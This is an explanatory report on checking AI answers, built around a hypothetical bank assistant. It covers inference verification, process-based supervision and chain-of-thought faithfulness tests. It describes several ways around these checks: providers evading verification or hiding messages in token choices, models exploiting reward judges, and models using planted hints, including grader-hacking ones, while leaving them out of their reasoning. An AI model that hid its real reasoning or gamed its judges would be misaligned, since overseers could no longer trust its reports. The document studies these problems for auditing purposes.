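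In Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider multiplies the thousands of activations at a token by a random matrix to compress them into a few numbers, which it sends with the text as a fingerprint. The verifier generates the same matrix, applies it to its own activations and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and the two sides didn't need a shared sampling seed.

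A matching fingerprint shows only that the declared model could have processed the text. Suppose an employee of the supplier types "I recommend product 507", feeds it to the declared model and records the activations. The fingerprint will match, although the model did not generate those words. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of *reconstructability* rather than generation.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that the gap matters less when the motive is money, because a cheating provider still has to run the real model. But if a model reads three to five times as fast as it writes, a provider could draft answers with a cheap model, have the real one read them, and possibly still save money. Someone who wants to steer customers towards a product may not care about the cost. For the highest confidence, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining both methods, so that Token-DiFR checks the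 choice of tokens.

A verifier can also check activations without rerunning the model. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider first sends a *commitment* to its activations, a short value that it can't later match to different ones. The verifier then picks some layers, and the provider has to prove what its activations were in those layers. On LLaMA2, the extra work took the provider 0.97% of the inference time and the verifier 0.12%, and the verifier needs no GPU. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the chance of catching a wrong output depends on which activations the verifier checks.

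### Demanding an exact match

A check that tolerates rounding differences will accept either of two tokens that nearly tie, so a provider could hide a message in a series of such choices. A bank has little reason to worry about this. It matters more for an agreement between rival governments to restrain AI development, where inspectors would have to check computations in a data centre that the other side controls.

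Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, has such agreements in mind and removes the tolerance altogether. Cankaya ran two common programs for language models, without special settings, and got bit-identical results whenever the following were the same:

- the type of GPU
- the software versions
- the number format and the kernels that handle it
- the way the work was split between GPUs
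- the batch size

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider has to log one extra whole number each time it runs the model. The content of other requests in the batch never affected the result, so this check doesn't require logging other customers' conversations. Some models with whole-number weights were exceptions, because their software added partial sums in whatever order they arrived.

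The verifier doesn't need the same GPU as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs bit for bit. Most tests covered individual parts of Qwen3-4B, a small model, but Cankaya also checked a pass through all 36 layers. The verifier can then use rounding errors as evidence of which hardware and software the provider used.

The list of conditions may be incomplete for some systems. Qi and colleagues saw one Nvidia library give varying answers on an H100 even when a prompt ran alone. An exact check is also slower than having the model read the answer in one pass. Because rounding can differ between reading and writing, the verifier has to repeat the provider's steps one by one, and it still needs the weights.

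### Proofs that hide the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* of inference lets someone check that a particular model produced an answer without seeing the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, for example the root of a Merkle tree. Along with an answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights. Some systems can hide the input too. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes one in which an auditor can verify an answer without reading the prompt, although the provider still sees it. A bank could therefore keep a customer's income private from the auditor.

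It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but a simple trick works for multiplying matrices, which is most of a model's work. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, with these rows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Second row | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 10, and multiplies B by them. The first row gives 5 × 3 + 6 × 10 = 75 and the second gives 101. Multiplying A by 75 and 101 in the same way gives 277 and 629. Multiplying C by 3 and 10 gives the same two results, so the claim passes. If the provider had written 23 instead of 22, C would have given 287 instead of 277.

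The check misses an error only if the random numbers cancel it, which is very unlikely when they come from a large range. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the check takes 48 million multiplications instead of 64 billion. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea and add a way to hide the numbers. They usually derive the random numbers from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't simply choose convenient ones.

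Producing a proof takes the provider much more computation than checking it takes the verifier. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitments, according to Karvonen and colleagues. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in a different model to save money. In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several universities and companies published a much faster system, FlashProve. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, according to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, and a proof takes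 up about 18.8 megabytes. Pogorelec's news report *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song gives a similar range, measured against the time ordinary software takes to read the same text.

Solberg explains that FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the top-scoring one after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than having the top score. Neither setting checks random draws. If BankGPT wrote "tracker" when that token had a probability of 24%, the proof couldn't show whether chance or the supplier picked the word. If the provider cut a reply short, the shortened reply would also pass.

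Solberg built a rival system, Sable, that covers every token, the random draws and the point where the answer stops. It proves a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and secret weights would leak after about 20,000 of them, so Solberg intends the system for models whose weights are public.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which sometimes behaves differently from the ordinary one. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B disagrees with the ordinary version on the top token at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's disagrees at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Answer quality may be affected much less, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Still, a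 provider that serves the ordinary version may be unable to prove an honest answer.

FlashProve-Next, Song's independent design, avoids this problem by checking the ordinary calculation within a margin for rounding. It saves work by proving only a random sample of steps. If a share *σ* of the work is bad, the probability that *k* samples all miss it is

*(1 − σ)ᵏ*

If half of the work is bad, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. It has to be this small because a dishonest provider could retry in private until the samples all missed the bad work, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts.

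By default, however, the guarantee covers only cheating on at least half of the work or half of the tokens. A provider that replaces just under half of the tokens in every answer can still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. The design targets providers that cut costs, and Song excludes small edits to the output. Changing "fixed" to "tracker" in a 200-token answer alters 0.5% of the tokens, which is far below either threshold. The system is also at an early stage. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

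Slow proofs are less of a problem for an audit than for a live service, because the bank doesn't need a proof of every answer. Wang suggests using them for high-stakes decisions and later audits. The supplier could keep the inputs and prove only the answer that a customer disputes, if it served a version of the model it can prove. It would have to publish the commitment before answering. Otherwise, it could wait for the complaint and then commit to whichever model suited it.

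*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a proof ties the output to the committed weights without showing that they form a sound model or one as large as advertised. Somebody still has to test the model. If a bank's risk committee demands proofs during its own tests, it can at least confirm later that the model it approved was the one that answered a customer.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

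Some chips can provide signed evidence of which software they run. They have a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a protected area that the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When software loads into the enclave, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an *attestation*. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The attestation also covers the weights, the template and the sampling code if the hash includes them.

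Running a model in an enclave takes far less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof, although suppliers disagree about how much it slows the model down. Nvidia promises "nearly identical throughput" in its technical brief for Blackwell GPUs, according to Tinfoil (2026). Tinfoil, which runs all its models in enclaves, calls the slowdown a "tax on every token". Nvidia acknowledges that copying data to and from the GPU can delay other work in this mode, and describes software changes that reduce the delay.

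However, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to *side channels*, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. The method limits the provider to particular GPUs and doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Someone also has to inspect the software behind the hash, because a chip will sign the hash of a faulty program too.

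For a mortgage complaint, it is probably reasonable to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the supplier. Nvidia has no obvious interest in which product the customer bought, while the supplier may have a reason to hide that it used a cheaper model. Two rival governments would find it much harder to agree on a chip manufacturer they both trust.

### The right model with the wrong income limit

Suppose the supplier can prove exactly how BankGPT produced its answer, including the declared weights, the input and every random draw, and the input contained the catalogue entry with the swapped digits. The proof is valid even though the income limit is wrong, because the declared model does write that limit when given that entry. The proof would be equally valid if the catalogue were correct and the model had recommended an unsuitable product. The investigator would know which model gave the advice,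 but would need other evidence to judge whether the advice was right.

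## Building the answer from separate, readable steps

An answer can be easier to judge if it is built in pieces that a person can check one at a time. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), an essay from the research organisation Ought, argues for this approach. A *process-based system* breaks a task into steps that people understand, and its developers judge each step on how well it does its own job. Developers of an *outcome-based system* train the whole system together, or "end to end", on the quality of its final results. Most real systems fall between the two.

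An outcome-based AI mortgage adviser might learn from records of which customers later kept up their repayments. A process-based one would learn from loan officers who judged each step before anyone knew how the loan turned out.

A system can have separate parts with sensible names and still not work in steps a person can follow. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one network that describes the position, one that predicts how a move will change it, and one that evaluates the result. But its developers trained all three together to win games, so the second network's prediction doesn't have to describe anything a chess player would recognise as a position.

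### Should I take iron supplements?

Stuhlmüller and Byun's main example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. The steps below are theirs, but the inputs and outputs are invented.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clarify the question | "Should I take iron?" | "Would a daily iron tablet make a healthy 30-year-old woman less tired?" |
| 2. Search | The clarified question and related search terms | 40 papers |
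| 3. Assess each paper | One paper and the question | Three answers: Are the topic and the people studied close enough? Is it a randomised trial, or an analysis that pools such trials? Is the risk of bias acceptable? |
| 4. Filter | 120 answers | The four papers with three yeses |
| 5. Summarise | Four papers | "Three of the four trials found less tiredness." |

If no paper passes the filter, the system loosens the question and searches again.

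Suppose the reader knows of a trial that the summary doesn't mention. She can look it up in the output of step 3 and find that the system rejected it because the participants were men over 60. If she thinks the limit on bias was too strict, she can change it and rerun the steps from that point without searching again. A chatbot might give her the same conclusion with the same four citations, but she couldn't see what it had left out.

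Stuhlmüller and Byun call their procedure "far from a great process", but they value it for splitting a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, an idea known as *factored cognition*. For example, someone who checks whether a trial was randomised needs to read only that trial. People can therefore demonstrate and correct the steps even if nobody can say whether the final advice was good. The designer can choose the steps or, because splitting up a task is itself a task, the system can choose them as it works.

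### The argument for judging steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue roughly as follows:

1. Many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, offer no outcomes to learn from, or only very expensive ones.
2. Where outcomes exist, developers have to use an imperfect measure of them. A capable enough system will find ways to raise the measure without doing the job.
3. If people understand what each part does and have good reasons to think it does it well, they don't need to train on outcomes, so they avoid both problems.

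The first premise is hard to dispute. A mortgage can last 25 years, and a bank can't wait that long to find out whether its AI assistant gives good advice. People already rely on process when they don't have past results to go on. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

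*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the second premise. An assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If raters instead judge each action on its own merits, the assistant can still change people's preferences, but it isn't rewarded for doing so.

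The third premise is the weakest. A judgement about a step is also an imperfect measure, because a step can look right without being right. Small steps are probably harder to fake than whole answers, but that depends on the task and who is judging.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that end-to-end training can almost always improve the score on any one measure, and that it destroys the meaning of the parts. In the iron example, suppose the developers retrain step 3 to raise readers' ratings of the final summary. Readers like clear conclusions, so the step starts passing small trials with dramatic results while still labeling them "risk of bias: acceptable".

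One defence suggested in the essay is to have one part of the system review every proposed change and reject any that improved the results by blurring the parts' roles. In the comments, Ivan Vendrov asked why the people running a system would add such a rule when they are under strong pressure to improve the results. He thought modular systems were more likely to survive because they are cheap. The maker of a robot arm, for example, can reuse a general vision network instead of training a new one. One reason for maintainers to care about process, raised in the same discussion, is that a system tuned only for results may fail when conditions change.

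Vendrov also doubted that process-based systems stay easy to understand as they grow. If a developer says what outcome a system was trained for, and in what environment, Vendrov expects to predict its failures better than those of thousands of lines of hand-written code. On that view, people should spend their limited time describing the desired outcome more precisely.

### Marking the working in mathematics

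Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics, where they could check both the answer and the steps leading to it. A single model wrote all the steps in one go, so these experiments tested feedback on steps rather than systems with separate parts.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to solve school-level word problems. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Each version then attempted every test problem 96 times, and the researchers took its most common answer to each.

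The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% for the one trained on outcomes and 22.3% for the one trained on human solutions, but they differed more in their working. Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the first version's contained a mistaken step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One such solution was to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

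The figures for mistaken steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions, to predict only whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps more often (85%) than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Recognising a sound step was apparently easier for the model than working out the answer. Training on its scores instead of on the answers cut the rate of mistaken steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because bad working seldom leads to the right answer in mathematics. In a field such as sales, misleading steps may well produce the desired result,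 a satisfied customer.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, ran a much larger comparison at OpenAI on harder, competition-style problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model trained on these labels gave every step a probability of being correct, and the score of a solution was the product:

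*score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

A solution with three steps at 0.9 scores 0.73. One with steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.4 scores only 0.38, because a single doubtful step lowers the score of the whole solution.

The researchers used the scores to pick one solution from up to 1,860 attempts at each problem, and the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of the test problems. They also tested the method on recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams that couldn't have been in the model's training data, with 100 attempts per problem. On these exams, the step-trained reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

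The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data. Feedback on steps again gave better results than feedback on final answers. They attribute this to the precision of step labels, which show where a mistake is, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is one somewhere in the solution. They also suggest that Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage in final-answer accuracy because the earlier team had far fewer step labels.

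Safety measures often make a model perform worse, but Lightman and colleagues found one that seemed to make it perform better. They tested it only on mathematics and science problems, and they used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Answering sub-questions in isolation

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested actual separation. Their question might be whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, and their method works as follows:

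1. The model reads the question and lists sub-questions, such as when each band formed.
2. It answers each sub-question in a new conversation that doesn't contain the original question. The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004.
3. If needed, it writes new sub-questions that use these answers.
4. It reads the original question again, together with all the sub-answers, and answers yes.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and with a version that used sub-questions but kept everything in one conversation. They asked 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets.

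| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one conversation | Sub-questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when the researchers put a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

If a model relies on its written reasoning, altering that reasoning should often change its answer, so a high figure in the second row is a good sign. The last row is more informative. Sub-questions in one conversation gave no protection against the user's suggestion, and the fall was even larger than with ordinary reasoning. Separate conversations cut the fall by more than half, because a conversation that asks only when The Shins formed doesn't include the suggestion. The remaining 9.2 points probably come from the first and last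 stages, which do include it.

Separating the steps lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, perhaps partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without the missing context. The experiment used only one model, from 2023, so newer models may lose less accuracy.

### Reasoning models learned from outcomes

The next big advance in mathematical reasoning came mostly from rewarding answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developer DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with one reward for correct final answers and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Neither reward depended on whether the individual steps were correct. R1-Zero's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

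DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps too, and gives three reasons why it didn't pay off:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models' labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive at scale.
- When a model judges the steps, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Retraining the judge takes more computing power and complicates the process.

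DeepSeek objects to using step scores in large-scale training, but agrees that they are good for choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues tested only the latter, so the two conflict less than they may seem to. For an auditor, DeepSeek's third reason is the most worrying. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can learn to write steps that look correct to the judge without being correct. Such training could make the written steps more convincing and less informative.

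DeepSeek's experience also supports Ought's admission that keeping a process readable can reduce performance. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and switched between languages. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the results slightly worse.

Rewarding answers works best when a program can check them, as with sums and code. DeepSeek found that longer training on a learned measure of which responses people prefer could lead the model to exploit that measure. Choosing a mortgage for a customer is closer to the tasks that rely on such a measure than to sums or code, so Ought's first two premises still apply to it.

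Later work on step feedback has mainly concerned where the labels come from. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a popular shortcut in which a program continues a solution many times from a given step and rates the step by how often the final answer is right. This takes little effort, but it judges steps by their outcomes again, so "2 days in a day" would get a good rating if it usually led to 12. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with ordinary code that checks whether each step's output has the declared form. This code can reject "quite good" as an income, but it will accept 26,000 when the customer wrote 2,600.

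### Fixed workflows and free-running agents

Developers who use a finished model face a similar choice. They can build a *fixed workflow*, in which a person decides in advance which steps the system takes and in what order, or a free-running agent, which decides after each step what to do next. A fixed workflow gives an auditor the same list of steps for every answer, but it is not necessarily process-based, because its developers may still tune every step for the final result.

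*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that commercial systems usually follow a fixed, hand-written workflow, because companies want simplicity, control and predictable costs. AI research assistants often have a fixed structure too, for example with separate agents for summarising pages and writing the report. This fits Vendrov's guess that modular systems would survive for economic reasons.

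Kumar and colleagues built workflows by hand for a range of tasks. Some steps in these workflows were calls to a language model that was given only part of the information. They compared the workflows with an agent that had the same tools, and with a single call to the same model without tools. The table gives the score and the cost per 100 questions for four of the tasks.

| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent | Single call |
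|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company finances (FinQA) | 75%, $0.12 | 32%, $0.95 | 62%, $0.14 |
| Tasks with medical records (MedAgentBench) | 87%, $0.64 | 69%, $0.65 | 0%, $0.22 |
| Working out dates | 84%, $0.28 | 93%, $0.99 | 52%, $0.10 |
| Questions about a small table of penguins | 63%, $0.21 | 72%, $0.54 | 93%, $0.05 |

The workflow did best on the two professional tasks, and the agent did best on the dates task. On the penguins task, both did worse than asking the model directly, so splitting up an easy task can make results worse. The comparison also somewhat favours the workflows, because their designers had time to tune them for each task. The model, DeepSeek-V3.1, is well behind the best models of late 2026, which may plan much better on their own.

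Other recent comparisons are just as mixed. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) examined systems that answer questions from documents, as BankGPT does. The agent was better than the fixed pipeline at rewording queries but worse at picking out the most relevant documents, and it cost up to 3.6 times as much. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) found that a structured workflow with several agents produced correct, working programs for factory scheduling in 59.3% of runs, compared with 33.3% for a single agent and 14.8% for a direct call. But the workflow used 66% more tokens than the single agent. The two described the problem correctly equally often, so nearly all of the workflow's advantage over the single agent came from writing code that ran properly.

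Extra structure doesn't help much by itself. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) tested three fixed procedures on programming, chess and mathematics. In one, the model criticised and revised its own answer; in another, it chose the best of three attempts; in the third, two copies debated before a judge. The researchers gave every method the same budget for improving its prompts, which earlier comparisons often hadn't done. Averaged over five models, the largest gain over a single call with step-by-step reasoning was 4.6 percentage points. The procedures used about two to four times as many tokens as a plain call. Harder problems didn't benefit more, and the gains varied widely between models.

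An added checking step may not be worth its cost. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) tested systems that match classical texts with their translations. A workflow with an audit stage cost 5.2 times as much as a direct call, while the agent alone cost 1.8 times as much. The audit helped a lot on whole documents, but the researchers couldn't establish that it improved on the agent's work on passages that people had already prepared.

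*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) describes the test closest to the mortgage case. Agents did the same 12 tasks, such as adding up a client's net worth, once with brief, vague instructions and once with instructions that specified the files and formats to use. They passed more checkpoints with the detailed instructions, at about the same cost. A bank can therefore get some of the benefit of a workflow just by telling an agent exactly what to do.

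Two trends work against readable steps. The first is that separate steps cost more to run. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent playing every role in a single conversation matched a team of separate agents and cost much less, partly because it could reuse earlier computation. But a single conversation lacks the isolation that kept the user's suggestion from influencing Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model, and none of these accuracy tests would detect that loss.

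The second is that developers increasingly leave the design to software. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), the model in an agentic system now chooses the workflow for each question, a choice the designer used to make. Kumar and colleagues also built a program that rewrites a workflow and the instructions for its steps, and keeps a change if the final answers improve. The workflows and steps their programs produced generally did better than the hand-made ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected this, and they also foresaw the danger that a step called "extract income" will gradually come to do something else.

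### A readable chain of opaque steps

Suppose the bank rebuilds BankGPT as a chain:

1. A language model reads the conversation and fills in a form with the customer's income, debts and deposit.
2. Ordinary code compares the form with the catalogue and lists the products the customer qualifies for.
3. A calculator works out the monthly repayment on each product.
4. A language model ranks the products, seeing only the form, the terms of each product and the repayments.
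5. A language model writes the recommendation.

*Thoughts on process based supervision*, a reply to Ought's essay, explains why such a design is appealing. If the system prints each step before carrying it out, people can read the printout to see what it is doing. But three of the five steps here are neural networks, which nobody can read.

The bank has still gained something, because most of the steps are now easy to check. Anyone can compare the income on the form with the customer's message, and steps 2 and 3 don't involve a language model. If the form has 26,000 and the customer wrote 2,600, the investigator finds the mistake in a minute and knows which part to fix.

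The bank also knows what could not have affected each step. The old assistant might have favoured product 507 because the template called it popular. In the new design, the ranking model never sees the word "popular", so the label can't influence the ranking. The bank can also rule out the effect of list order by shuffling the products and ranking them several times. These guarantees come from the design, so they don't depend on the model describing its reasoning honestly.

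They hold only if no unintended information passes between the steps. If the form has a free-text box, the first model could write "seems interested in 507" in it, and the suggestion would still reach the ranking. A form that accepts only numbers is safer, but it loses relevant details, such as the customer's remark that her contract ends in June. No later step can recover that remark, yet each will look correct to someone who checks it separately. A reviewer therefore has to judge the list of steps as well as each step.

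Mistakes can also add up. If each of five steps is independently right 98% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the chain is right only about 90% of the time. A single model that is right 93% of the time would give better advice, though its mistakes would be harder to find.

The remaining step, step 4, involves most of the judgement. The investigator can see that the model received an income of 2,600 and six suitable products, and that it ranked 507 first. As with the original assistant, the investigator can't see why it preferred 507 to 512. The bank could split the step further, into total cost, flexibility and risk, but a person or a system would still have to decide how much a lower rate is worth to a customer who may want to move house. A mortgage adviser can check that decision only by working out which product suits the customer, much as the underwriters did after the complaint.

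## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Most current models write a chain of thought before they answer. The model that ranks products in the bank's rebuilt assistant might write half a page about the customer's income and plans before it puts product 507 first. The investigator can then read that reasoning, but it explains the choice only if the choice depended on it.

### What makes a step faithful

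A step in a chain of thought is *faithful* if the answer depends on it in the way the text describes. Suppose the model writes:

1. The customer earns 2,600 a month.
2. Product 507 costs 780 a month.
3. That is 30% of her income.
4. The bank's limit is 35%, so she can afford product 507.

If the recommendation depends on these steps, changing the repayment in step 2 to 1,040, which is 40% of her income, should make the model reject the product. Similarly, the old assistant's remark that the income "comfortably covers" the repayments is unfaithful if a large drop in income does not change the recommendation.

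Written reasoning is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and *correct* if its facts and logic are right. It can be both and still have played no part in the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes how to produce such reasoning deliberately, by giving a model the right answer and asking for clear, convincing steps that lead to it. For example, a model given 408 as the answer to 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that 340 + 68 = 408, even though it didn't use these steps to get the answer. Similarly, a model can answer from memory and then cite a page that agrees, without having used the page. Conversely, if a model writes 17 × 4 = 78 and therefore answers 418, its reasoning is incorrect but *faithful*, meaning that it shows how the model reached the answer.

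Reasoning is *complete* if it mentions everything that influenced the answer. Suppose the recommendation depends on both the 30% calculation and product 507's place at the top of the list, but the reasoning mentions only the calculation. Each written step would be faithful, but a customer who read them all would not learn that the product's position affected the recommendation. Many researchers count such an omission as unfaithfulness too. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan et al., 2025), for example, requires the text to state every condition that influences the solution. Auditors benefit from distinguishing omissions from written steps that have no effect on the answer, because different tests detect them.

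### Planting a hint

To look for omissions, researchers add an influence of their own to the question and check whether the model mentions it. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed that models use their chains of thought to justify answers they took from superficial cues. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the test:

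1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Count the answers that switch to the hinted one.
4. Among these, count the chains of thought that acknowledge the hint's influence.

*acknowledgement rate = (switched and acknowledged) / switched*

For example, a model correctly answers that Jupiter is the planet with the shortest day. The researcher then adds, "An astronomy professor thinks it is Saturn." The model now writes that Saturn is a gas giant, that gas giants spin quickly, and that the answer is Saturn. Its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, so this case raises only the denominator of the rate. If 50 of 200 answers switch, and 20 of those 50 chains of thought mention the professor, the rate is 40%. The other 150 answers don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

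Hints at wrong answers give results that are easier to interpret than hints at right ones. Sun and colleagues hint at the right answer and count the cases where a wrong answer becomes right, but a model can also correct itself on a second attempt without help. Similarly, *CRoS* uses open-ended questions because, on a question with four options, a model that switched at random from the right answer would pick the hinted one a third of the time.

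The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises it and repeats its method. Chen and colleagues put six types of hint into multiple-choice exam questions:

- Sycophancy: a person in the conversation suggests an answer.
- Consistency: the model appears to have given that answer earlier.
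- Visual pattern: a mark, such as a tick, singles out one option.
- Metadata: data attached to the question contains the answer.
- Grader hacking: the answer appears in the code that will grade the response.
- Unethical information: the message offers an answer that somebody obtained without permission.

When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a longer chain of thought is not evidence of faithfulness. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for using the hints during training, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

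Young ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the runs that contained one. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Across all models, consistency hints had the lowest rate, 35.5%.

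These percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young classified the same 10,276 answers using three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Two teams' results could therefore differ by ten points only because they classified answers differently.

Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either. Sun and colleagues trained small models to list all the facts they were given before reasoning. On a set of hard competition problems, their four-billion-parameter model acknowledged the hint in about 96% of the relevant cases, compared with about 49% for a similar model with ordinary training. But a model that lists everything in the question will list the professor whether or not the professor affected its answer. An auditor would get a better list of possible influences without learning which of them affected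 the answer.

The hints that researchers plant in prompts seldom resemble what real users write. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithfulness without them, by asking models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model may answer yes to both, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but still not fully faithful.

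This check takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's weights. An investigator could ask BankGPT whether 507 suits the customer better than 512, and then whether 512 suits her better than 507. If BankGPT reliably says yes to both and gives good reasons each time, the order of the options probably affects its answer more than those reasons do.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

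Researchers alter a model's chain of thought to find steps that don't affect the answer. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this by cutting the text short and by inserting errors, and models could still reach the right answer.

An investigator could run both experiments on the four steps about product 507. The first is to cut the text after step 1 and make the model answer immediately. If it still recommends 507, it could have reached that answer without the later steps, though it may still have used them.

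For the second experiment, the investigator keeps steps 1 and 2, changes 780 to 1,040, and lets the model continue from there:

| What the model writes next | Recommendation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "That is 40%, which is over the limit." | Another product | The answer depends on the repayment |
| "That is 40%, so she can afford it." | 507 | The repayment had little to do with the answer |
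| "The repayment should be 780, which is 30%." | 507 | The model noticed the error and corrected it |

The last two rows end in the same recommendation but mean nearly opposite things. Counting only changed answers doesn't distinguish them, so someone has to read what the model wrote after the alteration.

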